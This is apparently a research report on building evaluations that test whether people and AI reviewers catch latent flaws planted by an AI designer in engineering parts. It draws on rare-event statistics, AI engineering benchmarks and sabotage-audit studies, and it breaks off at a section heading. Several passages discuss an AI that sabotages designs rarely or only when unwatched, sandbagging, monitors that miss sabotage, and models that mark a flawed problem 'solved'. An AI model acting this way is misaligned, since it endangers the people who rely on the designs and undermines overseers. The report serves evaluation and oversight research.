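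Adaptive stress testing uses a computer to choose test cases. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) trains a program to make a simulated system fail by controlling the system's surroundings, such as the wind or other aircraft. At every step the program chooses a disturbance. It receives a large reward if the system fails. If the system doesn't fail, the program receives a penalty, which is smaller the closer the system came to failing. The reward also includes the logarithm of each disturbance's probability, which penalises unlikely choices. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the program learns to look for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure.

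For example, suppose that a mast can fail after one gust that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring, or after three successive, independent gusts that each have a 5% chance. The chance of all three is 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000, so the program should select that sequence. A reviewer who checks only the strongest gust would miss the more likely failure.

One of the method's first uses was on ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The researchers couldn't see the software's internal workings, so they let the learning program choose the starting numbers for the simulator's random-number generator. The program could then replay any sequence it had found. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines failure as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

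A second version of the method compares two systems and searches for situations in which one fails and the other doesn't. Such a situation is by definition a revealing condition, so the organisers of a sabotage evaluation could use the method to check their matched pairs. A reviewer could use it to compare a new design with an older one that has a good service record. The reviewer would still have to explain any difference, because an honest redesign also changes how a product fails.

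*SimFusion* (2026) tests automated driving systems with a related kind of search, which switches between a fast, crude simulator and a slow, accurate one. Across three case studies, this search found on average 2.1 times as many failures as one that used only the accurate simulator, and 1.6 times as many as one that used an approximate model to choose the tests. The crude simulator alone ran many more tests than the accurate one but found fewer failures. A count of failures can include many versions of the same flaw, so the number of distinct flaws found may not have risen by as much.

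None of these searches can show that a design is safe. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) points out that stress testing gives no guarantees because it doesn't cover every scenario. The learning program can try only the disturbances that someone built into the simulator. It also uses the distance to failure to guide its search, so, like subset simulation, it can go wrong when that distance hardly changes until failure is near.

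### Estimating how many conditions are missing

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch. Reviewers can apply this capture-recapture method to lists of conditions. Suppose that one reviewer lists 20 conditions that could break a part and another independently lists 15, with 10 on both lists. The second reviewer found 10 of the first one's 20, which suggests that this reviewer finds half of all conditions. If 15 is half, there are 30 in total:

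N = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the reviewers named 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different conditions, so about 5 remain unseen. This estimate is very rough because the lists are so short. If only 8 conditions had been on both lists, the estimate would have been 37.5 conditions in total, 10.5 of them unseen.

A larger problem is that some conditions are harder to think of than others. Suppose, again with toy numbers, that there are 20 obvious conditions, which each reviewer lists 80% of the time, and 20 obscure ones, which each lists 20% of the time. On average, each reviewer lists 20 conditions, and 13.6 are on both lists. The formula then estimates a total of 29.4 conditions, with 3 missed by both reviewers. The true total is 40, with 13.6 missed by both. If neither reviewer would ever think of the obscure conditions, those conditions would not affect the estimate at all.

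Reviewers who share a checklist will agree more often and make the estimate even lower. If instead one specialist looks for fatigue and another for corrosion, their lists might have only 2 conditions in common, which would raise the formula's total to 150. Dividing the work this way is good for finding flaws but makes the overlap useless for estimating how many are left.

Good-Turing estimation, which grew out of wartime codebreaking by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, answers a slightly different question. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before:

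chance of something new ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total observations

Suppose a company has recorded 200 failures of its brackets and sorted them by cause, and 12 of the causes appear only once. The chance that the next failure has a new cause is then about 12/200, or 6%. To see why, imagine removing one of the 200 records at random. The chance that its cause does not appear in the remaining 199 is exactly 6%.

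The estimate covers only the kinds of use found in the records. If the company has never sold a bracket to a hot site, heat contributes nothing to the 6%. Reviewers' lists can cause a similar problem. If five reviewers copy the same checklist, each condition appears five times. Because no condition appears exactly once, the method estimates the chance of a new condition as zero.

Sabotage makes these estimates less reliable than carelessness does. The 6% applies to the next failure only if it comes from the same mixture of causes as the first 200. A saboteur who knows the company's records can always choose a cause that isn't in them, which raises the chance of an unrecorded cause to 100%. Sabotage affects the zero-failure bound less. If engineers pick the test conditions at random from real service after the design is final, 3,000 passes still limit the failure rate to 0.1%, because the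 saboteur can't control which conditions are tested. But a failure rate of up to 0.1% per storm is still a serious risk if the same storm would break every bracket the company has sold.

### Rare triggers in computer chips

Chip designers face a version of this problem with hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a circuit that stay inactive until several internal signals take rare values at once. Random tests seldom produce such a combination. In the toy example below, each signal takes its rare value in 10% of random tests, independently of the others. The last column applies if engineers can design tests in which each signal takes its rare value half the time.

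| Signals needed to trigger (toy example) | Chance per random test | Triggered in 10,000 random tests | Triggered in 1,000 aimed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% | Almost certain |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 1% | Almost certain |
| 8 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 98% |

Each extra signal in the trigger makes random testing ten times less effective, but only halves the effectiveness of aimed testing. The engineers don't need to know which signals form the trigger, because they make all the rare values more common. *MERO* (Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, 2009) presents a practical version of this idea. It selects tests that put every rarely active point in a circuit into its rare state at least a set number of times. In simulations on standard test circuits, it detected Trojans at least as well as random testing did, with about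 85% fewer tests on average.

A reviewer of an engineering design can likewise include heat, old age and shock in the load cases far more often than they occur in service, and can use importance sampling to correct for this when estimating a failure probability. But the parallel with chips is limited because no one can list everything that can happen to a bracket, whereas a chip has a finite list of signals and engineers can simulate the circuit to find out which values are rare. A mechanism missing from the reviewer's list won't become more common in the tests.

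### An AI designer that rarely sabotages

So far the rare event has been a load that breaks a flawed design. An AI system that designs brackets could also sabotage very few of them, and then the rare event would be its decision to plant a flaw. Engineers test for a flaw that causes failure once in 500 years by varying the loads on one design, but to test for a system that sabotages one job in 100,000, they give it many jobs and check what it produces.

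If a system completes 1,000 test jobs without sabotage, and the checkers would have recognised any sabotage, the zero-failure rule implies that its sabotage rate is probably below 0.3%. But a company that gave the system a million jobs could still receive up to 3,000 sabotaged designs.

A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so even a query that looks harmless may have a small chance of producing bad behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the elicitation probability. To get more information from each test, they measured it for a limited number of queries and used the highest values to predict how high it would go among many more.

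The prediction relies on extreme-value theory, like the estimate of a 500-year load. If p is the elicitation probability, the researchers convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

When the highest scores follow a Gumbel tail, they rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. As a toy example, suppose that the worst query in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and if the scores stay on the line, it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 should then have an exponent of 2.67, or a p of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 an exponent of 1.78, or a p of about 1.7%.

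Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the corresponding base models, using queries that asked for dangerous chemical or biological information. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

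The average forecast error over all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% figure covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The researchers acknowledge that relying on ten queries makes the forecast sensitive to which queries are in the test.

The method also assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. An AI system that sabotages only one type of pump, or only when it believes nobody will check, might have an elicitation probability of practically zero on every test job. The tail would then give no sign of what happens on the jobs it would sabotage. The behaviour in the experiments was also easier to recognise than sabotage. A computer can search an answer about chemicals for a particular word, but even an expert finds a sabotaged bracket hard to identify, so the measured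 probabilities would be unreliable.

Other researchers use much smaller models, so they can find the true probability by brute force. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied models with one, two and four layers. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure how often it chose particular words as its next output, and kept words with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, so plain random sampling would nearly always have returned zero.

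Importance sampling, aimed at inputs that produce the rare word, gave the best results in these tests. The main version of the alternative, activation extrapolation, splits the model's internal state into two parts and recombines parts from different runs. This turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many of those would produce the word. It did worse than importance sampling but better than random sampling. Because it doesn't need an input that triggers the behaviour, it might still work when nobody can find one, although it depends on the two parts being independent.

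Comparing such methods requires a score, and the choice of score can change which one wins. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, Wu and Hilton used

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7 on this scale, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. Penalising low estimates more heavily makes sense for safety, but an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates before scoring them, which required knowing the true probabilities.

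*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) proposed a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets users choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. It also introduced an estimation method that works on the model's internal states in stages, much like subset simulation. When the two kinds of error were penalized about equally, this method beat Wu and Hilton's activation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older method could score better because it tends to overestimate.

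For sabotage, the right way to score an estimation method depends on what happens after an alarm. If a high estimate only leads to an extra inspection, a method that overestimates is probably the better choice. If it stops production, false alarms are expensive and accuracy in both directions matters more. Neither study shows how well these estimates would work for sabotage, since predicting one word from a four-layer model is far simpler than predicting whether a large AI system will plant a flaw over hours of design work.

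## What have experiments on AI design work and sabotage review measured?

No one appears to have published an evaluation that plants rare-load or long-service flaws in AI-produced designs and counts how many reviewers catch. One may exist inside a company or in a specialist journal. The public evidence comes from experiments that each measured part of the problem. Some tested how well AI systems do engineering work, and others tested how well people and AI systems find flaws planted in machine-learning research.

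### What tests of AI engineering work check

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) used simulations to mark engineering designs written by language models, because very different designs can meet the same specification and a single answer key would not cover them. Its benchmark, EngDesign, has 101 tasks in nine fields, including structures, machines, control systems and computer chips. A program feeds each design's dimensions, settings or code into a simulation built for that task, and the design passes if it meets every stated requirement. Each task also has a working reference design, which shows that the requirements are achievable.

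OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall pass rate, at 34.4%, while GPT-4o passed 15.7%. The best pass rate was 28.6% in mechanical systems, which has only 7 tasks, and 50% in structures, which has only 13. All of these models are at least a year old, and newer ones would very probably do better.

Guo and colleagues report their main results by engineering field rather than by kind of load, so the scores don't show how models handle extreme loads, fatigue or ageing. A design with a fatigue flaw would fail only if the task's author had asked for a particular fatigue life. Simulations in the control tasks can calculate gain and phase margins, which describe how far a controlled machine's behaviour can change before it becomes unstable. As with the toy bracket, checking the margin can reveal a weakness in a design that passes.

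Design work also involves a chain of steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. In *StructureClaw*, Qin, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whole chains, from a request through a computer model and a structural analysis to a report. Their benchmark contains 150 scenarios, and an attempt succeeds only if it passes every check for its scenario. Fifty of the scenarios give a clear written request for a structure such as a steel frame or a truss. On these, agents built on nine language models succeeded in 82.9% of attempts when they could choose from a set of specialised engineering instructions, and in 22.0% when they had only generic instructions. The best agent, built on GLM-5.2, reached 97.3% with the specialised instructions.

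With generic instructions, the agents built a structural model in 87.0% of attempts, but the model matched the reference in only 25.0% of attempts, so a plausible file is not good evidence that an agent did the task correctly. The agents were also inconsistent. Even with specialised instructions, they succeeded in all three attempts at a scenario only 67.3% of the time, so one good run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

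In another 50 scenarios, the agents received requests with missing, invalid or conflicting information, or their actions failed along the way. They succeeded in 82.6% of attempts and asked for clarification in 95.8% of the cases that called for it. These results are encouraging, but a request with an obvious gap is easier to question than one that looks complete and leaves out a rare load. The remaining 50 scenarios started from images or drawing files, and the success rate fell to 53.2%.

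The structural models in this benchmark include loads and load combinations, but the agent's task is to reproduce those given in the request. An agent that added an unrequested rare load might fail, because the grading requires a one-to-one match with a reference model. The main results include no checks of fatigue or ageing. Qin and colleagues name nonlinear analysis as a next step. Engineers need it to predict collapse and other large deformations.

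### Simulations that run but are wrong

*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a language model produces a simulation that runs without errors but describes the wrong machine. The researchers gave 34 models written descriptions of mechanical systems, such as pendulums, vehicles and robot arms, and asked for simulation code. The benchmark has 84 tasks, 50 of which involve only rigid parts. For those 50, each model made 1,000 attempts with varying dimensions and masses. The researchers compared every result with an expert's simulation of the same machine.

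Claude Opus 4.8 passed every check in 91.4% of these attempts, and GPT-5.2 in 86.0%. The eight best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, averaged 73.0%. But 90.1% of those models' simulations ran to the end, so 17.1% of attempts finished with wrong results. A user who checked only that the simulation finished would have accepted nearly one faulty result for every four good ones.

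The failures in the 17.1% vary in seriousness. In 12.6% of attempts, the simulated machine moved differently from the expert's. In the other 4.5%, it moved the same way but failed another check, such as whether its masses and joints matched. Some of those differences may be harmless, but others may resemble latent flaws. For example, a weight that falls under gravity alone moves the same way whatever its mass, so a simulation of the fall won't reveal a wrong mass. The error matters only when another force acts on the weight. A reviewer who knows what the inputs should be can find such an error without a new load case by checking the inputs as well as the motion.

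Errors in gravity and loads were the rarest kind, making up about 1% of the parameter errors that the researchers classified for five open-weight models. Language models therefore seem good at copying loads from the description. The benchmark didn't test whether they would add a load that the description leaves out.

In the hardest tasks, the models had to build flexible parts before assembling the machine. Opus 4.8 completed 65.4% of these assemblies and GPT-5.2 completed 59.6%. Many models placed a table at the wrong height because they allowed for its feet but left out half the thickness of its top. The researchers checked each part's material, mass, shape and three lowest natural frequencies, the rates at which the part vibrates by itself. None of the checks measures strength, fatigue or ageing. The natural frequencies are a poor test for fatigue because they depend on the part's overall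 mass and stiffness. A small change in shape could raise the stress at one point and halve the fatigue life while hardly changing the frequencies.

Gerstmayr and colleagues also found many human errors in the tasks that the best models had failed. They estimate that the best commercial model uncovered about as many mistakes in the task descriptions and expert solutions as it made itself in the rigid-part tasks. Organisers of a sabotage evaluation should expect similar mistakes in the designs they consider sound.

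### What happens when an AI designer works to a checklist

An outside checker can remove many of a language model's errors if those errors break a rule it checks. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs beams, trusses and frames to Chinese standards. A language model proposes the dimensions and materials, and a finite-element program calculates the stresses and movements. Another program then compares these with the limits in the standards. If the design breaks a rule, the system prompts the language model to correct it, giving the rule and the size of the violation. It repeats this up to ten times, then tries to improve designs that comply but score poorly on qualities such as economy.

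On 44 test cases, the share of compliant designs rose from 56.8% without this feedback to 98.6% with it. Without the feedback, using several AI agents instead of one made no difference. About six of the 440 runs with feedback ended in a design that still broke a rule. All of these designs were frames, and the system marked them as failures.

The checks cover maximum stress, maximum deflection and the slenderness of members in compression. Luo and colleagues describe no checks for extreme events, fatigue or ageing, and the structural models are linear, so doubling the load doubles the deflection. The 98.6% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the designs would survive a rare storm or twenty years of vibration.

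Feedback also reduced average material use by 5.8%, and the average of each design's lowest safety factor fell from about 10.4 to 6.7. Without feedback, 43% of the designs broke a rule despite the high average safety factor, so some must have been far stronger than necessary while others were too weak.

Luo and colleagues interpret the fall in safety factor as the removal of redundant margin, and a factor of 6.7 is still generous for the loads they checked. But spare strength can also protect a structure against conditions that nobody checked. As a toy example, suppose one part's safety factor fell in the same proportion because its stress rose by 54%. With the exponent m = 5 from the earlier fatigue examples, its fatigue life would be 1.54⁵ ≈ 8.7 times shorter. An honest AI designer that keeps trimming a part until it only just passes the listed checks could therefore leave it vulnerable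 to conditions those checks don't cover.

| Test | Tasks | Best result | Extreme loads | Fatigue or ageing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 101 design tasks in nine fields | 34.4% | No separate results | No separate results |
| Qin and colleagues | 150 structural workflows | 97.3% on clear written requests | Only loads in the request | None in the main results |
| Gerstmayr and colleagues | 84 mechanical simulations | 91.4% on rigid machines | No strength check | None |
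| Luo and colleagues | 44 beams, trusses and frames | 98.6% | None described | None described |

### Noticing a flaw without rejecting the problem

Most of the design and simulation problems in these tests had a solution. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, tested whether models would object to a problem that had none. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One version in each pair was valid, and the other had a single changed value or assumption that made it physically impossible. For example, the stated load might exceed the beam's collapse load, or a disc might spin faster than its bursting speed.

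Two independent methods had to agree on every answer to within one part in a million. For three of the five types of problem, a third program also confirmed the flaws. The researchers gave both versions to 14 language models without warning them that a problem might be flawed. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". They counted a reply as a rejection if it chose "cannot solve" or withheld an answer.

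Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each rejected all 30 flawed problems. Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together failed to reject 12 of 90. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but in 11 of them the model then answered a corrected version of the problem and still reported the original as solved.

Most of these cases involved a beam lying on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. The loads make one end lift off, but the flawed problem includes a gauge reading that shows that end moving down. Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, ignored the gauge, calculated the lift-off correctly and marked the problem as solved. An engineer who read the whole reply would have learned about the faulty reading, but a program that checked only the status would have missed it. Similarly, a design review that mentions an overload in its notes but approves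 the part could have the same effect as one that misses the overload.

AI raters decided whether a reply had stated the flaw. The raters agreed closely with one another, but no human checked their classification. The evidence for the 11 corrected answers is stronger because Yang and Wang also compared the numbers in the replies with the solutions to the corrected problems.

Older models failed in other ways. In 14 of the 30 flawed problems, Claude Sonnet 5 checked a condition that should have revealed the flaw, but drew the wrong conclusion from the result and missed the flaw. Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in eight of the problems it failed to reject, but in five of those it gave numbers for a situation that couldn't exist.

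Skill at solving problems did not reliably predict skill at rejecting flawed ones. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, GPT-5.5 solved 16 and Opus 4.8 solved 19, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 flawed problems and Opus 4.8 rejected only seven. A company that chose its AI reviewer by problem-solving scores alone could therefore choose the worse one.

False alarms were rare except from the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which rejected 14 of the 30 valid problems and 10 of the flawed ones, always because the calculation was too hard to do by hand. If the test had included only flawed problems, those 10 rejections would have looked like a modest ability to find flaws. The other 13 models rejected problems 279 times in total and named the planted flaw in 275 of those cases.

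The wording of the status also affected the results. Yang and Wang retested four models from one company, replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the type of defect and a reason. Three of the four rejected significantly more of the flawed problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones. A reviewer's measured catch rate may therefore depend partly on the form the organisers provide.

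The text of every flawed problem included the contradiction, such as an overload or an excessive speed. A model had to work out that the beam would collapse under the stated load, but didn't have to think of the load itself. The experiment therefore provides evidence mainly about conditional detection and very little about anticipation.

### How often reviewers find flaws planted in research

Reviewers do much worse when flaws are hidden in a long record of someone's work. In the game run by Shenoy and colleagues, 25 people made 104 audits of sound and sabotaged AI research. Across all possible pairs of one audit of a sabotaged record and one of a sound record, the sabotaged record received the higher probability of sabotage 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The 95% interval ran from 37% to 77%, so the reviewers may have been unable to tell the two apart.

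Weak discrimination is a bigger problem when sabotage is rare. The organisers had sabotaged about half of the records, and the reviewers knew this. Shenoy and colleagues calculated that if only 1% of records were sabotaged, and reviewers raised an alarm when they put the probability of sabotage at 50% or more, only about 1.6% of alarms would be correct.

The sabotaged records contained 33 planted flaws. Seventeen were major, meaning they would leave the main conclusion badly distorted unless corrected. On average, a reviewer had a 21% chance of fully identifying a major flaw and a 13% chance of fully identifying a minor one. Sixteen of the 33 flaws were not even partly identified by any reviewer.

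Finding one flaw did not mean a reviewer had found the rest. In one record, four of the five reviewers fully identified the same major flaw and the fifth partly identified it, but none found the other two major flaws. Similarly, a bracket that is weak under shock could also have a fatigue flaw, and a reviewer who stopped after finding the first flaw would miss the second.

Extra reviewers helped. One human audit scored 21.9% on average, with half credit for partly identified flaws. Taking the better result of two audits for each flaw raised the average to 33.9%, but it would have been about 39% if all flaws had been equally hard and reviewers had missed them independently. Pooling all three to six audits of each record gave 47.0%. These figures assume that somebody can pick out the correct diagnosis, which may be difficult because reviewers often had little confidence in their correct answers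 and listed wrong ones next to them.

The strongest AI systems were probably better at finding flaws than individual people. Fable 5.1 fully identified 31.8% of the flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol 27.3% and GPT-6 Astra 25.8%, compared with 17.4% for people. The AI systems also had fewer resources, since the people could run experiments and consult AI-written audits. But there were only ten research questions, and the 95% interval for each system's advantage narrowly includes zero. People and AI systems also found different flaws. Human reviewers together fully identified 14 of the 33, and adding all the AI reports raised this to 20. Five of the 17 major flaws were not fully identified by any person or AI system.

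One researcher produced all the sabotage, so the rates could be quite different for another saboteur. The main results also group flaws by whether they are major or minor, not by whether they are omissions or false statements, so they can't show whether reviewers found a missing step harder to notice than a wrong one.

Sabotage may be easier to detect in code. Ward, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT Sabotage Evaluations for Automated AI R&D*, gave AI agents machine-learning tasks to sabotage while other language models monitored them for suspicious behaviour. Some tasks called for a model that works on familiar data but fails to generalise to other data, like a bracket that holds its usual load but breaks under a rare one. The monitors could detect sabotage in code, and combining several monitors' outputs worked well, but Ward and colleagues think monitoring may not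 be reliable enough where the stakes are high. The monitors also had more trouble detecting sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately performs below its ability.

### Tests that never exercise the important condition

The best evidence that omissions are hard to find still comes from Litvak's psychology papers, in which all seven errors that every AI system missed were deletions. A larger experiment, *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026), includes a related kind of flaw. *Tampered ML* took descriptions of experiments from published machine-learning papers and made a flawed copy of each, typically changing only 2% of the text. In one category of flaw, the changed experiment no longer contained the situation in which the method under test would be useful, so its result couldn't show whether the method worked, much as a test on a smooth road can't show whether a shock absorber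 works.

The benchmark contains 1,858 pairs. An AI system saw both versions in each pair and had to choose the sounder one. It did this twice, with the order reversed the second time, and scored only if it was right both times, so guessing would give 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Fable 5 declined 7.8% of the pairs and scored 79.6% on the rest. Stronger models generally did better in every category of flaw, including the one with the missing situation.

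The order in which the two versions appeared made a large difference to some models. Opus 4.6 chose the sound version about 66% of the time when each order was counted separately, but chose it in both orders for only 43% of the pairs. When a model was right in only one order, it was usually the one with the sound version first. An AI reviewer that compares a new part with its predecessor could have the same weakness, so it would be sensible to run the comparison in both orders.

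Some models that chose the flawed experiment said they preferred it because it was more specific, openly disclosed a questionable step, or followed common practice. A design file with a detailed, conventional list of load cases might likewise seem more trustworthy than one that includes an unusual case, even if the unusual case is the one that matters.

Opus 5's score of 77.9% is hard to interpret for two reasons. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that several models found easy, so the score would probably be higher on a full range of flaws. Human checkers also estimated that only 86% of the pairs were valid. A model that judged every valid pair correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 90%, so Opus 5 was closer to the practical maximum than it appears.

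On the other hand, the models knew that one version in each pair was worse and could compare it with the sound one. A reviewer of a new bracket has neither advantage. The test also did not measure a false-alarm rate, because the models had to choose one version and could not answer that both experiments were sound.

### How far the results apply to physical designs

An experiment that nobody ran is like a load case that nobody checked, but a missing load case is easier to notice. Design standards list many of the load cases that a structure must survive, so a reviewer, or even a simple program, can compare the design file with the list. Research has no comparable list of the experiments that a question requires. A standard doesn't help when it omits the load case too, as New York's building code did with the diagonal wind on the Citicorp Center.

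Engineers can also check a design in a simulator, without relying on the designer's argument. The finite-element program and code checker used by Luo and colleagues raised compliance by 42 percentage points, and no program can decide as reliably whether a piece of research has answered its question. In another recent sabotage evaluation, described by Shenoy and colleagues, monitors detected more attacks when they could run and probe the finished product, although they still missed some. Catch rates from research records may therefore underestimate how often reviewers would catch design flaws that appear under a simulated load.

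The same rates may be too optimistic for flaws that appear with age. A reviewer of research code can run it and see what it does, and none of the research reviewers had to predict how an object would change over twenty years. A design reviewer who suspects fatigue has to calculate the stress at a small point, choose a material law and allow for scatter, or wait for the result of a long test.

A major flaw in the game run by Shenoy and colleagues distorted the main conclusion, so a reviewer who knew the subject might have found it odd and looked for the cause. With a latent flaw, the reviewer has no such clue because the nominal result is correct.

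The experiments can't be combined into a single catch rate for AI reviewers of physical designs, because nobody appears to have measured and published how often an AI reviewer of engineering designs thinks of the condition that exposes a flaw. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 rejected 87% of impossible problems. Suppose, for illustration, that they would also detect 87% of design flaws once they knew the condition. They would then catch 17% of latent flaws if they thought of the condition 20% of the time, and 69% if they thought of it 80% of the time. GPT-6 Astra rejected every impossible problem, so under the same assumption its catch rate would equal how often it thought of the condition.

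## How should an evaluation with delayed and rare-load flaws be built and scored?

An evaluation can use a part as simple as the toy bracket to measure how often reviewers think of the condition that reveals the flaw. The protocol below uses the bracket throughout, and the numbers are again illustrative.

### The specification and the matched pairs

The organisers first write down what the bracket has to do. It must hold a pump outdoors for 20 years, and no more than 5% of copies may break from fatigue in that time. Each year it goes through 500,000 ordinary load cycles and 5,000 with twice the stress range. About once a decade, a valve in the pipe slams shut and the pressure surge jolts the bracket.

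The cycle counts form the load spectrum. Organisers who have recordings from a real pump can convert them into a stress history and count the stress ranges, for instance by the reservoir method that the magazine New Steel Construction describes. This method treats the graph of stress over time as a full reservoir. The engineer drains it from the lowest point, records the depth there as one stress range, and repeats this at the next lowest point until no water is left.

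The specification should describe the service without listing the checks. The organisers can describe the valve and the pipe, and let reviewers work out the force of the surge. Reviewers have nothing to anticipate if the specification gives the surge as a 17 kN shock, but if it leaves out the valve, even a perfect reviewer couldn't know about the surge.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) shows why the specification needs checking. Mahmud gave 12 AI models 114 matched pairs of chip designs written in code, one version at a time, and asked whether each design met its specification. Only one design was misjudged by all 12 models, because the specification did not match the supposedly correct version. If every reviewer misses a flaw, the mistake may therefore be in the organisers' specification or design.

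Next, an engineer designs a sound bracket, and the saboteur makes a second version with lower resistance, higher stress or faster ageing. Both versions go through the routine checks, and the organisers discard the pair if either fails. The flawed version may pass with a smaller safety factor, say 1.6 instead of 2.0. The organisers should make the safety factors of sound and flawed designs overlap across the whole set, so that reviewers cannot identify the flawed ones by this number alone.

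Planting a flaw can leave traces, such as a newer file date or a changed comment. *CatchBench* (2026) proposes testing for these by building a simple detector that looks only for artefacts of planting and seeing whether it can separate flawed cases from clean ones. The saboteur may also have changed something else by accident. *EduPluginBench* (2026), a test of AI-written educational software, includes a planted fault in its results only after a separate check has confirmed the fault and shown that unrelated functions work as before. For the bracket, the organisers can check that the weight, mounting holes and nominal stiffness are unchanged.

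### Confirming that the flaw is real

Passing the nominal case shows that a flaw is hidden, but the organisers also need to know that it does harm. They should have a team independent of the saboteur simulate both versions under the condition that reveals the flaw, because reusing the saboteur's stress calculation would repeat any error in it. The team should use different software from the reviewers' and model the stressed points in finer detail. The organisers should not show reviewers the results. For a part as cheap as a bracket, they can also build several copies of each version and test them until they break.

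A few wrong labels can badly distort the results. Mahmud started with 120 simulator-labelled pairs. Six of the "buggy" designs later turned out to have correct logic and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six pairs accounted for 59 of the 118 bugs that the models appeared to miss. Removing them cut the combined miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%.

Engineers who did not plant the flaw should then examine both versions with the simulation results and say whether they would refuse to release the flawed one. They should also check that someone could diagnose the flaw from the material that reviewers receive. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), experts correctly diagnosed 81.5% of 65 planted software defects. The organisers may want to keep the undiagnosed flaws, but they should report them separately, since reviewers may have had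 no fair chance of finding them.

### How large the effect has to be

One measure of severity is the rise in the probability of failure over the design life, L:

ΔP = P_flawed(L) − P_sound(L)

In the earlier fatigue example, a 15% rise in stress increased the share of brackets that break within 20 years from 2% to 23%, so ΔP is 21 percentage points. The other measure is the share of design life lost:

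loss = 1 − T/L

Here T is the age at which the flawed design stops meeting its requirement, or L if it never does. The specification allows only 5% of copies to break, and the flawed design reaches that limit after 12 years, so it has lost 40% of its design life. Setting T by the lifetime of a typical flawed bracket, which is 30 years, would show no loss.

For rare loads, a small rise in probability can still be serious. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety, a body of reliability specialists, bases its target failure probabilities on the consequences of failure and the cost of preventing it. When prevention has a normal cost, its *Target Reliability* suggests 1 in 10,000 a year for minor consequences, such as the collapse of a silo, 1 in 100,000 for an office building, and 5 in a million for a hospital. In the earlier bell-curve example, the sound bracket's failure probability was about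 1 in a million a year and the flawed one's was about 3 in 100,000. The flawed bracket would exceed the target in an office building but not in a silo, so the specification has to state what the bracket's failure would cause.

JCSS says the targets exclude failures from human error, so a firm can't use them to decide how much sabotage to tolerate. JCSS also recommends stricter targets for parts that break without warning, and looser ones where loads or resistances are very uncertain.

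Uncertain data make the threshold harder to apply. Suppose fatigue tests leave the life of each bracket uncertain by a factor of two in either direction (a 95% range). The best estimates of the age at which 5% of copies have broken are 24 years for the sound design and 12 for the flawed one. The sound design then has a 30% chance of falling short of 20 years, and the flawed one has a 7% chance of reaching it.

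A sensible rule is to accept a pair only if each label is at least 95% certain. With this much uncertainty, the sound design's estimated life has to be at least 36 years and the flawed design's at most 11, a ratio of 3.2. If the stress exponent m is 5, the flaw has to raise the stress by 26%. That would reduce a nominal safety factor of 2.00 to 1.58, which still meets a required factor of 1.4.

The versions with and without the flaw share most of their uncertainty because they use the same metal and carry the same loads. The organisers can therefore know that a flaw cuts the design's life to a third without knowing either version's life accurately. They still need the absolute limit on life, because a reduction from 150 years to 50 would not matter.

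The load model was more uncertain for the rare-load pair. Replacing the bell curve with the Gumbel curve raised the sound bracket's failure probability to about 3 in 100,000 a year, which also breaches the office-building target. The organisers would have to strengthen the sound design until it met the target under both curves, or drop the pair.

JCSS's *Reliability* instead combines uncertainty about the model and the data into a single failure probability. This works well for deciding whether to build something, but less well for labeling test pairs, because one wrong assumption can mislabel every pair at once and an average would hide that. The 95% rule excludes moderate flaws, so the measured catch rate applies only to flaws with large effects. Moderate flaws may be harder to notice.

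### The review arms

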